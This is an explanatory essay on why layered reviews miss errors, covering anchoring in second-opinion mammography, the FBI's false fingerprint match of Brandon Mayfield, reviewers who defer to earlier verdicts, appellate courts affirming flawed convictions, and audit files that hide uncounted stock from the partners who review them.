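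The pair of readers found 83 per cent of the cancers in the months of blind reading and 76 per cent in the months of visible reading. For every 1,000 women, blind reading would find 0.9 more cancers at screening and leave 0.6 fewer to appear later, but it would also lead to 4.4 more recalls. That is about five extra recalls for each extra cancer found, and most of the additional women recalled did not have cancer.

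The researchers assigned whole months rather than individual women to each method, but two years of alternation should still have produced similar groups. The difference in overall sensitivity was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but the difference in cancers found per 1,000 women (7.4 against 6.5) could have been (p = 0.14).

Under the programme's rule, a second radiologist could add a referral but not cancel one. So unless the first radiologists behaved differently in the blind months, the extra referrals must have come from women the first radiologist had not referred. Second radiologists were less likely to refer a woman when they knew the first had seen nothing wrong.

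In the larger comparison of second readers in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, knowing the first decision had a visible effect only when the first reader had recalled the woman. This differs from the Dutch result, perhaps because of what happens after a disagreement. In the Dutch programme, a second reader who knew that her colleague had passed a woman also knew that her own decision alone would send that woman for tests, which might have made her more reluctant to recall her. Where someone else settles disagreements, a recall by one reader only leads to another look. If so, the Dutch effect came partly from deference, as second readers weighed the consequences of a recall, and only partly from anchoring.

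The extra recalls also depended on the rule for settling disagreements. In follow-up work on the Dutch mammograms, a third radiologist decided afterwards which women to recall when the first two readers had disagreed. Blind reading then recalled slightly fewer women than visible reading (2.2 against 2.3 per cent) and still found more cancers (6.8 against 6.3 per 1,000), though nobody tested those two differences statistically. Adding the third radiologist also reduced the number of cancers found by blind reading, from 7.4 to 6.8 per 1,000.

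### The Madrid fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners have the same problem. Their reasoning is usually hard to reconstruct, but the investigation of one false match was detailed enough to show what several reviewers knew and when. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General, traces the error from the first computer search to the FBI's apology.

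On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent images of the fingerprints on it to other countries. At the FBI, an examiner named Terry Green marked seven features on one of the prints and searched databases that held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people. The searches returned lists of similar prints. The fourth print on one list was from the left index finger of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom police had fingerprinted after an arrest in his teens, though Green didn't yet know his name.

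Even the first verdict came after a colleague's encouragement. While Green was still comparing the two prints, he asked Michael Wieners, the head of his unit, to look at them side by side. Wieners said the comparison looked good, and Green then finished his examination and declared a match.

FBI rules required another examiner to verify every match. Wieners chose John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who was working on contract, and Massey confirmed the match on 19 March. Wieners then discussed the case with Green and Massey and agreed with them without making a full examination of his own. The upper left part of the print didn't correspond to Mayfield's finger at all. Wieners later said this had bothered him from the start, but he accepted Green's explanation that this part came from a separate touch.

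At least two more colleagues looked at the prints informally. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time he had. Green showed the prints to the other because he was proud of the match. That examiner worried about several differences, including in the upper left, but he returned the prints without finishing and may have mentioned his concerns in passing. Green completed his report on 20 March. In a further "peer review", another unit head checked the format and paperwork but not whether the prints matched.

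In April the Spanish police laboratory told the FBI that its own comparison was negative. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism division that it was absolutely confident in the match. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. His lawyers questioned the match, and the court appointed Kenneth Moses, an experienced examiner from outside the FBI. On 19 May Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police announced that they had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day, after two weeks, and the FBI withdrew its identification on 24 May.

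| Examiner | Role | What he knew about earlier opinions | His conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | First examiner | Wieners thought the comparison looked good | Match |
| Massey | Official verifier | An FBI examiner had already declared a match | Match |
| Wieners | Unit head, informal review | Green and Massey had both declared a match | Match |
| Moses | Court's expert | The FBI had declared a match | Match |

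Everyone who confirmed the match knew that an earlier examiner had already declared it. An international panel convened by the FBI concluded that knowledge of Green's verdict had "tainted" the later examinations. Wieners told the investigators that his high regard for Green and Massey had biased his own review.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General was more cautious about Massey and did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had biased him. He declined an interview and had left no notes, since the rules did not require any. He had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, which suggests that he took some care, and he didn't depend on Green for work or promotion. The investigators also gave weight to the matching conclusion of Moses, who had no reason to fear contradicting an FBI colleague.

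The comparison with Moses is good evidence against pressure from colleagues as the explanation, but much weaker evidence against anchoring, because Moses also knew the verdict he was checking. In a later presentation, he said that after he found eight matching features, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification." He too had trouble with the upper left of the print, and at first couldn't tell whether it came from the same finger. When he couldn't find its features in Mayfield's prints, he concluded that it might belong to a different finger or another person, which allowed him to keep the match.

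The two men's fingerprints were unusually alike, which is a simpler explanation for much of the agreement. As many as ten features lay in similar positions in both, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General considered this a major cause of the error. A computer search through millions of prints is designed to find the closest candidates, so when the right person is not in the database, it can return the stranger whose print is most likely to fool an examiner. Ken Smith, a member of the panel, had seen 25 to 30 false matches in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one had started with a computer search. Examiners who did not know Green's verdict might have made the same mistake.

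The Spanish examiners knew that the FBI had matched the print to Mayfield, but they did not accept the match. After an FBI delegation explained it to them in person, the Spanish laboratory had three teams re-examine the print. They found seven features that seemed to fit Mayfield, but also differences that they couldn't reconcile. They rejected a separate touch as an explanation because the pressure was consistent across the whole print. However, they had already reached a negative result of their own, so any loyalty they had would have favored that result.

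### Seeing what should be there

The records of Green's work are unusually direct evidence of selective search. Fingerprint examiners look for places where a ridge ends or splits in two. Green had marked seven such places in the Madrid print for the computer before he saw Mayfield's print. Afterwards he changed his reading of five of them, each time making the Madrid print look more like Mayfield's. Once the investigators had Daoud's fingerprints, they could see that Green's original reading was correct for four of the five.

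Green's chart for the Spanish police showed 15 points of agreement between the Madrid print and Mayfield's. Ten corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger, though Green had identified the type of feature correctly in only three of them. The other five had no counterpart on Daoud's finger. The investigators concluded that Green had seen features in the blurred Madrid print because he had seen them in Mayfield's clear one, and called this circular reasoning.

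Even smaller details misled him and Wieners. Wieners found a pair of tiny dots between two ridges "very persuasive" because they also appeared on a print from Mayfield's army service. The dots did not appear on another impression of the same finger from the same day, or on the prints from his teenage arrest. The examiners accepted small marks as real when they fitted Mayfield, but treated marks of the same quality as distortion when they did not.

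Green's record of the features changed, which would not have happened if he had simply adjusted too little. He would then have seen the same features throughout and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. But Green started from a suspect's fingerprint, not another examiner's verdict, so his records can't show that Massey or Moses searched in the same way. Massey, however, began with both the suspect's print and the news that a colleague had found a match. A verifier who reads features from the suspect's print back into the crime-scene print will do so even under blind verification, unless he records what he sees in the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's.

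The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that what the examiners learned about Mayfield probably contributed to the laboratory's failure to reconsider the match, although the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's faith in its own examiners mattered more. When the examiners first declared the match, they didn't know that he was a Muslim or that he had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case, but they knew both by the time of the Spanish objection. Wieners admitted that the laboratory might have looked again with more scepticism if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American television advertisements.

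It is hard to tell from the laboratory's statistics how often verifiers simply agreed with the first examiner. Wieners had led his unit since 2001, and in that time it had completed thousands of identifications, but no dispute between an examiner and a verifier had reached him. The first examiners may have been careful because they knew that someone would check their work, or the verifiers may have rarely objected. Verifiers had another reason to agree, because a dispute had to go to a supervisor, who might then have to decide that either the examiner or the verifier had made an error.

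### Anchoring on one's own first score

When the laboratory re-examined the print after the Spanish had named Daoud, Green still thought it was Mayfield's. Wieners soon came to believe it was Daoud's, but he doubted his own objectivity and kept quiet. People may therefore anchor on their own earlier verdicts as well as on other people's.

*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether academic reviewers, who often barely change their scores after reading the authors' reply, anchor on their first scores. In a randomised trial with 108 participants, one group scored a paper with a deliberate flaw, then received a corrected version and could revise their scores. The other group saw only the corrected version. Anchoring on the low first scores would have kept the first group's revised scores below the other group's, but the trial found no significant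 evidence of this.

This result doesn't contradict the skin trial, because the reviewers in Liu and colleagues' trial saw their own earlier score, knew what they had based it on, and learned that this basis no longer held. A pathologist who gives a second opinion sees someone else's conclusion, and nobody tells her that it rests on a mistake. Liu and colleagues' trial, with 108 people, could also have missed a modest effect. Its result still makes it less likely that every earlier number, whatever its origin, shifts a reviewer's judgment toward it.

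*Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, an article in Times Higher Education, describes a separate experiment in which other people's scores clearly influenced scholars' ratings. Scholars rated a research proposal and then saw a range of ratings supposedly from experts in their field. The researchers had in fact set these at random above or below each scholar's own rating. Of the scholars who saw them, 47.1 per cent changed their rating. Nobody did in a control group that could revise but saw no other ratings. Women were 13.9 per cent more likely than men to change their rating, particularly in fields where most researchers were men.

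Scholars changed their ratings in response to invented ones that contained no information about the proposals. They couldn't have known this and believed that experts had disagreed with them. Some may have changed their ratings because they thought the experts were more likely to be right, which would be deference rather than anchoring.

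## Why appellate courts leave trial errors standing

Unlike a pathologist giving a second opinion, appeal judges are not always free to contradict the first decision. The law requires them to leave many trial rulings alone even where they would have ruled differently, and it limits what they may look at. Some trial errors therefore survive an appeal even when the judges follow every rule.

An invented American robbery trial shows how. A shopkeeper picks the wrong man out of a line-up and tells the jury she is certain. Five other things also go wrong:

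- A laboratory analyst tells the jury that a hair from the shop "matches" the defendant's, which hair comparison can't establish. The defence lawyer doesn't object.
- The police have a report about another suspect, but they never hand it over.
- A detective threatened the defendant until he confessed. The detective denies this in court, and the judge believes him.
- The judge lets the jury hear about an old burglary conviction that many judges would have kept out.
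- The judge misstates the law when instructing the jury, although the defence lawyer objects.

The jury convicts, and the man appeals.

### Where each error drops out

Appeal judges generally consider only the objections that a lawyer made at trial. This gives the trial judge a chance to fix a mistake immediately, and it discourages lawyers from keeping quiet about one so that they can raise it on appeal if they lose. An error that nobody objected to will therefore probably stand. Appeal judges can correct it only if it was obvious and serious enough to have affected the result.

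The record is closed as well. The judges read the transcript, the exhibits and each side's written arguments, but they hear no witnesses and take no new evidence. The report on the other suspect isn't in any of those papers. If the defendant ever learns of it, he has to start a separate post-conviction case. (Reviewers who work from an audit file can have the same trouble.)

Next comes the *standard of review*, which sets how wrong a ruling must be before appeal judges may overturn it. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, notes that nearly every opinion of the federal appeal courts announces one. Three are common:

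- Under *de novo* review, which applies to questions of law, the judges decide the question afresh and owe the trial judge no deference.
- Under *clear error* review, which applies to a trial judge's findings of fact, they must be firmly convinced that the finding was a mistake. If they merely doubt it, it stands.
- Under *abuse of discretion* review, which applies to judgment calls such as what evidence to admit, the ruling stands if a reasonable judge could have made it.

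Appeal judges leave the detective's lie uncorrected because the trial judge heard both men and could plausibly have believed either. They let the burglary evidence stand because some reasonable judges would have admitted it. They defer even more to a jury's verdict, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and deciding whether any reasonable jury could have convicted on it. One confident eyewitness is usually enough, so they leave the shopkeeper's mistake uncorrected too.

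The remaining error is the wrong jury instruction. The defence objected, the mistake is on the record, and the appellate judges need not defer to the trial judge on a point of law. But they must still disregard a *harmless error*, one that made no difference to the verdict. If the error violated the Constitution, the prosecution must show beyond a reasonable doubt that it was harmless. The judges look at the rest of the evidence, find an eyewitness who was certain, a confession and a matching hair, and decide that the jury would have convicted anyway.

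| Error at trial | Why it survives the appeal |
|---|---|
| Overstated hair evidence | Nobody objected |
| Hidden police report | It isn't in the record |
| Detective's false denial | The judge's finding was plausible |
| Old burglary conviction | The ruling was within the judge's discretion |
| Mistaken eyewitness | A reasonable jury could have believed her |
| Wrong instruction on the law | The other evidence made it seem harmless |

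All of that other evidence is false or misleading, but the earlier steps kept the appellate judges from questioning it. When the judges apply the harmless-error test, they compare the one error they can see with this evidence, so they are measuring the trial's verdict against the trial's other mistakes. Courts do sometimes reverse because of the combined effect of several small errors, but they count only the errors they have recognised.

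### What happened to people who were innocent

Garrett's study of 200 convicted people later cleared by DNA tests includes defendants who lost at these steps. An Illinois court convicted Ronnie Bullock in 1984 of raping a nine-year-old girl in Chicago. She had picked him out of a line-up, and so had a twelve-year-old victim of a similar attack. He appealed, arguing among other things that the identification procedure had been suggestive, and the appeals court dismissed his claims as meritless. Two further petitions in the state courts failed. In 1991 a federal court threw out another because he hadn't properly taken his claims through the state courts first. The physical evidence had been missing, but his lawyer got access to it in 1994, and DNA tests on the girl's underwear cleared him after he had spent eleven and a half years in prison.

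Courts gave written reasons in 133 of the 200 cases. For each main type of evidence, Garrett counted how many people in these cases had challenged it after their conviction, by any legal route, and how many had won a reversal that was not later overturned.

| Evidence used at trial | People convicted with it | Never challenged it | Challenged it and lost | Challenged it and won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
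| Eyewitness identification | 104 | 57 | 43 | 4 |
| Forensic evidence | 77 | 52 | 19 | 6 |
| Informant's testimony | 30 | 18 | 11 | 1 |
| Confession | 20 | 7 | 13 | 0 |

Some people appear in more than one row because prosecutors often used several kinds of evidence against the same person. All the eyewitnesses were wrong, yet more than half of the people they identified never challenged the identification. In total, 45 of the 133 people challenged none of the four kinds of evidence.

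Most of these errors therefore never came before the appeal judges. Garrett suggests that some people may have had no legal argument, or no new facts to support one, while others may have had poor lawyers or lost their chance by not objecting at trial. American law also offers few constitutional claims that directly address whether evidence was false, though a convicted person can argue that the police broke the rules when they collected it.

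Twenty-nine people claimed that the police had indicated to the witness which person they suspected, and all 29 lost. Three lost on procedural grounds, one because the court considered any error harmless, and 25 because the court saw no merit in the claim. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *Manson v. Brathwaite*, a judge may admit an identification that followed suggestive police conduct if it still seems reliable, and the witness's certainty counts in its favour. As Garrett points out, the police suggestion may itself have made the witness certain. A judge who applies this test can therefore count an effect of the suggestion as evidence that the identification is reliable.

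The forensic errors are more troubling in one respect, because many of them were in the trial transcript. In a preliminary review of 61 trials, Garrett found that the prosecution's forensic experts had given improper testimony in 35. At the trial of Jimmy Ray Bromgard in Montana, a hair analyst testified that two people's head hair would be indistinguishable about one time in a hundred, and that the same was true of pubic hair. He then multiplied the two figures and told the jury that both would match only once in ten thousand. He had made up the one-in-a-hundred figure, and he had no basis for treating the two comparisons as independent. But someone has to notice a mistake like this before anyone can raise it, and many defendants couldn't afford an expert. In his preliminary review, Garrett found only two trials in which the defence had one.

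Verneal Jimerson brought the only successful challenge to an informant. The police had concealed that they offered his co-defendant, Paula Gray, inducements to testify. Gray was a mentally disabled juvenile who, like Jimerson, was innocent but had been convicted.

### The comparison group

Courts reversed the convictions of 14 per cent of the 133 people before DNA testing cleared them. Excluding death-penalty cases, which courts reverse far more often than others, the rate was 9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the matched group. Both rates are well above the 1 or 2 per cent that Garrett gives for criminal review in general. About half of the reversals in each group rested on factual claims.

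To build the matched group, Garrett paired each of the 121 non-capital cases with the first reported decision that fitted. The matched cases had no DNA testing, so nobody knows how many of the defendants were guilty.

Daniel Holland's case, which Garrett matched with Bullock's, shows the difficulty. An Illinois court convicted him in 1981 of raping a teenager, based on two identifications and his own confessions. The trial judge found that he had been in a "very severe physical confrontation" with the police. Holland had suffered serious injuries on the day of his interrogation, including two broken ribs. An appeal court ruled that the police had coerced the confessions and ordered a new trial. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed and restored the conviction, and the US Supreme Court affirmed it. In 1990 a federal judge ruled in Holland's favour, but a higher court overturned that ruling,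 reasoning that the effects of any beating had "dissipated" before he confessed. He asked for DNA testing in 1996, and a judge refused. He apparently died in prison in 2005. At least five courts reviewed his case and disagreed repeatedly, but none of their rulings shows whether he committed the rape.

If some of the matched group were innocent, the comparison would make the courts look worse at recognising innocence than they were. Suppose a quarter of them were innocent, and that courts reversed the convictions of innocent people 4 percentage points more often than those of guilty people. The measured gap would then be only 3 points. That can't fully explain Garrett's result, because he found a slightly lower reversal rate for the exonerees. The size of the groups matters more. With 121 people in each, a rough calculation suggests that the exonerees' true reversal rate could be anywhere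 from 8 points lower than the matched group's to 6 points higher. Courts may therefore have had some ability to recognise innocent people, but if so it was too weak for a study of this size to detect.

The matched group also had a higher share of eyewitness cases involving an acquaintance, usually the accused in a rape case (18 of 65, compared with 8 of 158 among the exonerees). Disputes in such trials tend to be about consent, which raises different arguments on appeal than mistaken identity does.

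Still, the two groups challenged the evidence against them about equally often. Among people whom an eyewitness had identified, 43 per cent of the matched group and 45 per cent of the exonerees contested the identification. The exonerees presumably knew from the start that they were innocent, but nothing in the appeal process turned that knowledge into something a judge could act on.

### How often federal courts reverse

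Reversals are also rare across all federal appeals, though the official statistics need careful reading. According to U.S. Courts, appeal judges reversed 7.9 per cent of the cases they decided on the merits in the year to September 2025, compared with 7.6 per cent the year before. The rates for groups of cases in this table combine some of the official categories.

| Type of appeal | Reversed, year to September 2024 | Reversed, year to September 2025 |
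|---|---|---|
| Civil, except prisoners' cases | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Criminal | 5.8% | 7.5% |
| Prisoners' petitions | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Government agency decisions | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 9.2% | 4.3% |
| All | 7.6% | 7.9% |

The national reversal rate rose for criminal cases in 2025 and fell for bankruptcy cases, mainly because of one appeal court in each category. The appeal court for the District of Columbia recorded 153 reversals in 176 criminal cases, and without it the national criminal rate would have been 5.4 per cent. The likely reason is President Trump's pardon, in January 2025, of people convicted over the attack on the US Capitol. In *United States of America v. Glenn Allen Brooks* (2025), the D.C. Circuit vacated the trial court's judgment and told it to dismiss the case as moot. If the statistics count such orders as reversals, most of the increase in the criminal rate does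 not reflect errors at trial. In bankruptcy, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, decided 417 of the year's 648 appeals and reversed only one. Without that court in either year, the bankruptcy rate would have risen from 9.7 to 11.7 per cent.

Judges reversed 7.9 per cent of the cases but affirmed only about 67 per cent. They dismissed most of the rest, or ended them by refusing a prisoner the certificate he needed to appeal. When judges reverse part of a ruling and affirm the rest, the official tables count it as affirmed. Roughly 14,400 of the year's 40,411 appeals ended without a decision on the merits, on what U.S. Courts classes as procedural grounds, such as default or lack of jurisdiction.

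These statistics also give some idea of how much attention an appeal receives. According to U.S. Courts, judges heard lawyers argue in person in only 24 per cent of the cases they decided on the merits. The share was 51 per cent in the Second Circuit and 10 per cent in the Third, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey. U.S. Courts classes 86 per cent of the rulings as unpublished, which generally means they set no precedent. The figures don't show how many of the appeals were hopeless and so may have deserved only a short unpublished ruling.

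### Why affirmance is so common

Scholars have borrowed explanations for this from economics, political science and psychology.

Economists start with how cases reach the appellate courts. The losing side decides whether to appeal, and either side can offer a settlement. If appeals were expensive and both sides could predict the result, litigants wouldn't file hopeless appeals and would settle those that were sure to succeed, so judges would mostly see close cases and might reverse about half. Litigants would presumably also take the standard of review into account, so a deferential standard would reduce the number of appeals but not necessarily the share that succeed.

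The actual reversal rate is far below half, so many people must be appealing with poor prospects. That makes sense for prisoners, who have little to lose and nobody to settle with, and their petitions succeed much less often than ordinary civil appeals. But even in civil cases, where money is at stake and settlement is possible, judges reverse only about one in nine. Overconfident litigants could account for some of this, as could defendants who appeal to delay paying. To measure how much, researchers would need experts to grade a random sample of appeals without knowing how either court had ruled.

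Political scientists have studied judges' own attitudes as a possible explanation. If appeal judges vote for the results they prefer, they will often affirm trial judges who share their preferences. Reversals should then be more common when presidents of different parties appointed the trial judge and the appeal panel. Attitudes towards plaintiffs and defendants could matter too. Eisenberg and Heise (2015), in *Plaintiphobia in State Courts Redux?*, describe earlier studies in which defendants did better than plaintiffs on appeal, and they offer both judges' attitudes and the selection of cases as possible reasons. *Beware of Numbers* (2002), a reply to articles that had inferred a bias against plaintiffs from such figures, criticises the articles for offering generalisations about the public instead of evidence about how appeal judges reason. The criticism has some merit, since weaker appeals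 could explain a gap in success rates just as easily as hostile judges could.

A third explanation is that judges affirm because the rules require it. If so, they should reverse most often on questions of law, less often on findings of fact, and least often on matters of discretion. The official tables can't be used to test this because they don't record which standard of review applied. In the studies that Eisenberg and Heise describe, appeal courts overturned jury verdicts more often than decisions by judges sitting alone, even though the law protects a jury's findings of fact at least as strongly. That is some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, but jury trials also involve jury instructions and rulings on evidence, which give the losing side more to appeal against.

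Psychologists would point to *status quo bias*, a preference for leaving things as they are, and *omission bias*, the tendency to feel worse about causing harm by acting than about allowing equal harm by doing nothing. To an appeal judge, affirming may feel like doing nothing. She may therefore feel less responsible for leaving an innocent man in prison, where the jury put him, than for freeing a guilty one.

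An experiment could separate this last explanation from the others. Researchers would give judges the same file on a pure question of law, telling a random half that the trial judge had ruled for the plaintiff and the rest that he had ruled for the defendant. Judges who ignored the ruling would side with the plaintiff equally often in both groups, so the two affirmance rates would add up to 100 per cent. If 60 per cent affirmed in each group, the total would be 120, and the extra 20 points would be the effect of the ruling. Selection couldn't explain this effect, because the researchers chose the case, and political differences couldn't, because they assigned the two versions at random. The standard of review couldn't explain it either, since the law allows no deference on such questions. The skin-biopsy trial used the same design, and like that trial, this experiment would leave open whether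 the judges were anchoring or choosing to trust a colleague.

### A flood of immigration cases

Judges have long suspected that workload affects the results of appeals. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, thought that heavy caseloads had made appeals courts more deferential to trial judges. John Gibbons, another federal appeals judge, wondered whether this deference partly explained his colleagues' impressive productivity. Caseloads rose for decades while reversal rates fell, which fits this suspicion, but reversal rates would also have fallen if people had begun to bring weaker appeals.

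Huang found a better test in a surge of immigration appeals. From 2002 the federal immigration agency sped up its handling of deportation cases, and tens of thousands of appeals from its decisions went to the federal courts. Most went to the Second and Ninth Circuits, where the number of incoming cases rose by more than 40 per cent, while the other circuits saw little change. Huang found that these two courts then began to reverse trial judges less often in ordinary civil appeals, such as copyright, civil rights and injury cases, which had nothing to do with immigration.

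The added workload probably caused the fall in reversals. The courts neither caused nor expected the surge. Immigration appeals go straight from the agency to the circuit courts, so they couldn't have affected civil cases by crowding the trial courts. Huang left out criminal and prisoners' appeals, where a single change in the law can shift the results of many cases. He also found that reversals fell during an earlier crisis, when five of the Second Circuit's thirteen seats were vacant and the remaining judges had to share the work.

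If Huang is right, two people with identical cases could get different results because one lived in a circuit with a long queue of unrelated immigration appeals. He calls such differences "silent splits" because the courts still cite the same standards of review but apply them less strictly.

Shay Lavie, a legal scholar, published another analysis of the episode in 2016. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, he used the same data as Huang but different statistical methods. Huang found fewer reversals in both the Second and Ninth Circuits, while Lavie found a fall only in the Second Circuit, of 1.3 percentage points. Lavie took this as a sign that the quality of the Second Circuit's decisions had suffered.

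Jon Newman, the Second Circuit judge who had once recounted his own court's reversals, took offence. Newman (2017), in *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation*, accepted the figure of 1.3 points but not the conclusion. He made four main objections:

- The judges' burden hadn't grown nearly as much as the number of filings. Filings in the Second Circuit rose by 66 per cent from 2001 to 2005, but by his count of the court's calendars, the number of cases that went before panels rose by only 16 per cent.
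- Lavie had assumed that reversals take longer to write, which would tempt a busy judge to affirm. Newman thought they were often quicker, because a reversal may need only one good argument from the appellant, while an affirmance has to answer all the major ones. He cited reversals of three to seven pages and affirmances of twenty to thirty-five.
- A fall of 1.3 points was tiny, and a slight change in the mix of cases could explain it.
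- Lavie hadn't named a single case that the court should have reversed.

The first objection makes the supposed cause smaller but still leaves an increase of 16 per cent. The second depends on a handful of opinions that Newman chose himself, and according to the blog, reversals do take longer in the Sixth Circuit. Statistics of this kind can't supply what the last objection requires, though somebody could have drawn a sample of affirmances from the busy years and had outside experts read them.

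The third is harder to judge. A small change in the reversal rate can reflect a large change in the miss rate. Suppose that 13 per cent of the civil rulings on appeal were wrong, and that the court never overturned a sound one. If reversals then fell by 1.3 points, the miss rate would have risen by 10 points, because all the lost reversals would come from that 13 per cent. But the court might instead have stopped overturning some sound rulings, which would be an improvement. Or the appeals themselves might have become weaker. Longer queues, for instance, make an appeal more attractive to a defendant who wants to delay paying. Lavie conceded that he couldn't rule out a change in the mix of cases.

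The data may also vary too much to reveal an effect of one or two percentage points. According to the blog's figures, the Second Circuit's reversal rate in civil cases was below 3 per cent before it jumped to more than 11 per cent in 2005, which is within the period of both studies.

The most recent attempt to check the result, Howell's *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?* (2026), reproduced Huang's estimates from Huang's data but not from CourtListener, a large public database of court opinions. Howell attributes the difference to the database's uneven mix of published and unpublished rulings. This is plausible because courts are more likely to publish an opinion when they reverse, but the effect may also depend on exactly which cases are counted.

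Howell then tested whether adding judges leads to more reversals, as it should if too much work makes judges affirm. Across 24 state appeal courts between 1970 and 2024, each added judgeship went with a rise of 0.50 percentage points in the reversal rate, according to the paper's text, though its results table shows about 0.3. Either estimate could be due to chance, and Howell's reported range runs from a fall of 0.31 points to a rise of 1.31. Only four of the courts had both gained four or more judges at once and had enough earlier data for Howell's before-and-after comparison of large expansions. Howell used a computer to classify how cases ended, and about 14 of the 100 classifications he checked were wrong. The test could have missed a real effect of the size that Lavie and Newman were arguing about.

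Based on Huang's study, which remains the better evidence, overworked judges probably let some rulings stand that they would otherwise have reversed. We don't know how many of those rulings were wrong.

### When deference makes sense

Defenders of deference usually argue that the trial judge and jury saw the witnesses. An appeal judge who reads "I'm certain it was him" doesn't know whether the witness hesitated, looked at the prosecutor or burst into tears. If she substituted her own view of the facts, she might introduce more errors than she corrected, like a reviewer who overrules a better-informed colleague.

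The strength of this argument depends on the kind of error. Watching a witness may help a jury spot a liar, but many of the eyewitnesses in Garrett's cases probably believed what they were saying, and a sincerely mistaken witness looks much like an accurate one. The argument is weaker still for laboratory evidence. A jury can learn little from watching an analyst testify about whether a probability was invented, and an appeal judge with a transcript and an independent expert would be better placed to catch the error.

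Courts also leave errors standing for the sake of finality. Witnesses die or forget, so a second trial ten years later may be less accurate than the first. Victims want the case to end, and people need to be able to rely on a judgment. These benefits exist even when the verdict is wrong, so courts accept some errors to keep them. But some errors do more harm than others, since a company that wrongly loses a contract dispute has lost money, while Bullock lost more than a decade.

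Appeal judges also have a good reason to concentrate on questions of law. A trial judge who wrongly believes a detective harms one defendant, but if an appeal court lets a mistaken reading of a statute stand, other judges may copy it in hundreds of cases.

In March 2026, the Supreme Court extended deference to a case where nobody disputed the facts. The asylum seeker in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* had told an immigration judge about the dangers he had fled, and the question was whether what had happened to him amounted to persecution. The Court ruled unanimously that federal appeal judges must generally accept the immigration authorities' answer "unless any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary", as García Hernández explains in *Supreme Court asylum decision burdens already overworked DOJ*. Appeal judges can't overturn that answer merely because they, or even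 most judges, would have decided differently.

The immigration judge's chance to watch the witness can't justify this deference, because both layers start from the same undisputed facts. The Court instead reasoned that Congress had restricted appeals in immigration cases in 1996, and it read the law as part of that effort. The ruling settles what Congress wanted, but it provides no evidence that immigration judges are better than federal judges at recognising persecution.

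García Hernández objects that the first layer is in no condition to be trusted more. Almost 2.5 million asylum cases were pending in September 2025. The number of immigration judges fell from 735 to 634 in a year and then to 557, and the Justice Department cut the permanent membership of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews their decisions, from 28 to 15. In April 2025 the acting head of the immigration courts instructed judges and board members to dismiss asylum requests without a hearing. If overwork and such instructions raise the share of decisions that are wrong, and the new standard raises the share that federal judges must leave alone, more errors will survive for both reasons. For example, if an immigration court made twice as many mistakes and federal judges missed 90 per cent of them instead of 60, three times as many would stand.

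## What an audit file hides from its reviewers

In a company audit, the first-layer auditors write the record of their own work, and the reviewers above them learn most of what they know about the audit from it. Appeal judges can't look outside the trial record, but a court reporter took it down while both sides watched.

Auditors examine a company's financial statements and give an opinion on whether they are fair. As they go, they write *working papers*, which set out what they tested, what they found and what they concluded. Together these papers make up the audit file. A large audit typically has five layers:

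| Layer | Job | What this person mostly sees |
|---|---|---|
| Staff auditor | Carries out the tests and writes them up | The company's records, stock and employees |
| Senior | Runs the daily work and reviews the staff's papers | Working papers and some company records |
| Manager | Reviews the senior's work and the harder judgments | Working papers |
| Engagement partner | Leads the audit and is responsible for the opinion | Summaries, papers on the riskiest areas, the company's executives |
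| Engagement quality reviewer | Approves the report before the firm issues it | Selected papers, and what the partner and team say |

The engagement quality reviewer is usually another partner in the firm. The PCAOB, the US regulator of company audits, explains the role in *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023). Under its standard AS 1220, the reviewer evaluates the team's most important judgments by reading its papers and talking to the partner and other members. She can't have led either of the company's two previous audits. She may approve the report only if, after a careful review, she isn't aware of a significant deficiency, such as a conclusion without enough evidence. Even a careful reviewer may be unaware of a problem that nobody wrote down.

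### A warehouse nobody counted

Suppose a bicycle maker reports $60 million of stock in five warehouses. To check that the bicycles exist, a staff auditor attends the year-end counts at four of them. The fifth is three hours away and the deadline is close, so she accepts the company's count sheet. It lists $9 million of bicycles, but $4 million of them were returns that the company has scrapped and never written off. The warehouse manager tells her on the phone that a lot of the old stock has gone. She assumes he means it was sold and doesn't write it down.

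Her working paper reads: "Attended year-end counts. Agreed count sheets to stock listing. No exceptions." The senior adds up the count sheets and gets $60 million, which matches the company's ledger. The manager sees that the team attended the counts and moves on to how the company valued the bicycles. The partner reads one line about stock in a summary. When the quality reviewer asks him whether stock caused any trouble, he honestly says no.

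Four people have now reviewed the work, and the accounts are still wrong by $4 million. To find the gap, one of them would have had to get a list of warehouses from another source, such as the leases, and compare it with the counts the staff auditor attended. A form with one line per warehouse and a space for the attendee's name would also have exposed it. The phone call is harder to recover, because nobody can list every remark someone might have made.

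More reviewers would hardly help. Suppose staff auditors make 100 errors, and 40 of them leave nothing suspicious in the file. If four reviewers in turn each catch half of the visible errors that reach them, about 4 of the 60 visible errors remain, along with all 40 hidden ones. A fifth reviewer would reduce the total from about 44 to 42.

Some omissions are easier to spot because inspectors know which tests the standards require and can see that the file doesn't contain them. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) mentions a team that checked a subsidiary's stock only by reviewing the company's own reconciliation. Its *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) describes an audit in which KPMG tested no controls over whether certain stock existed.

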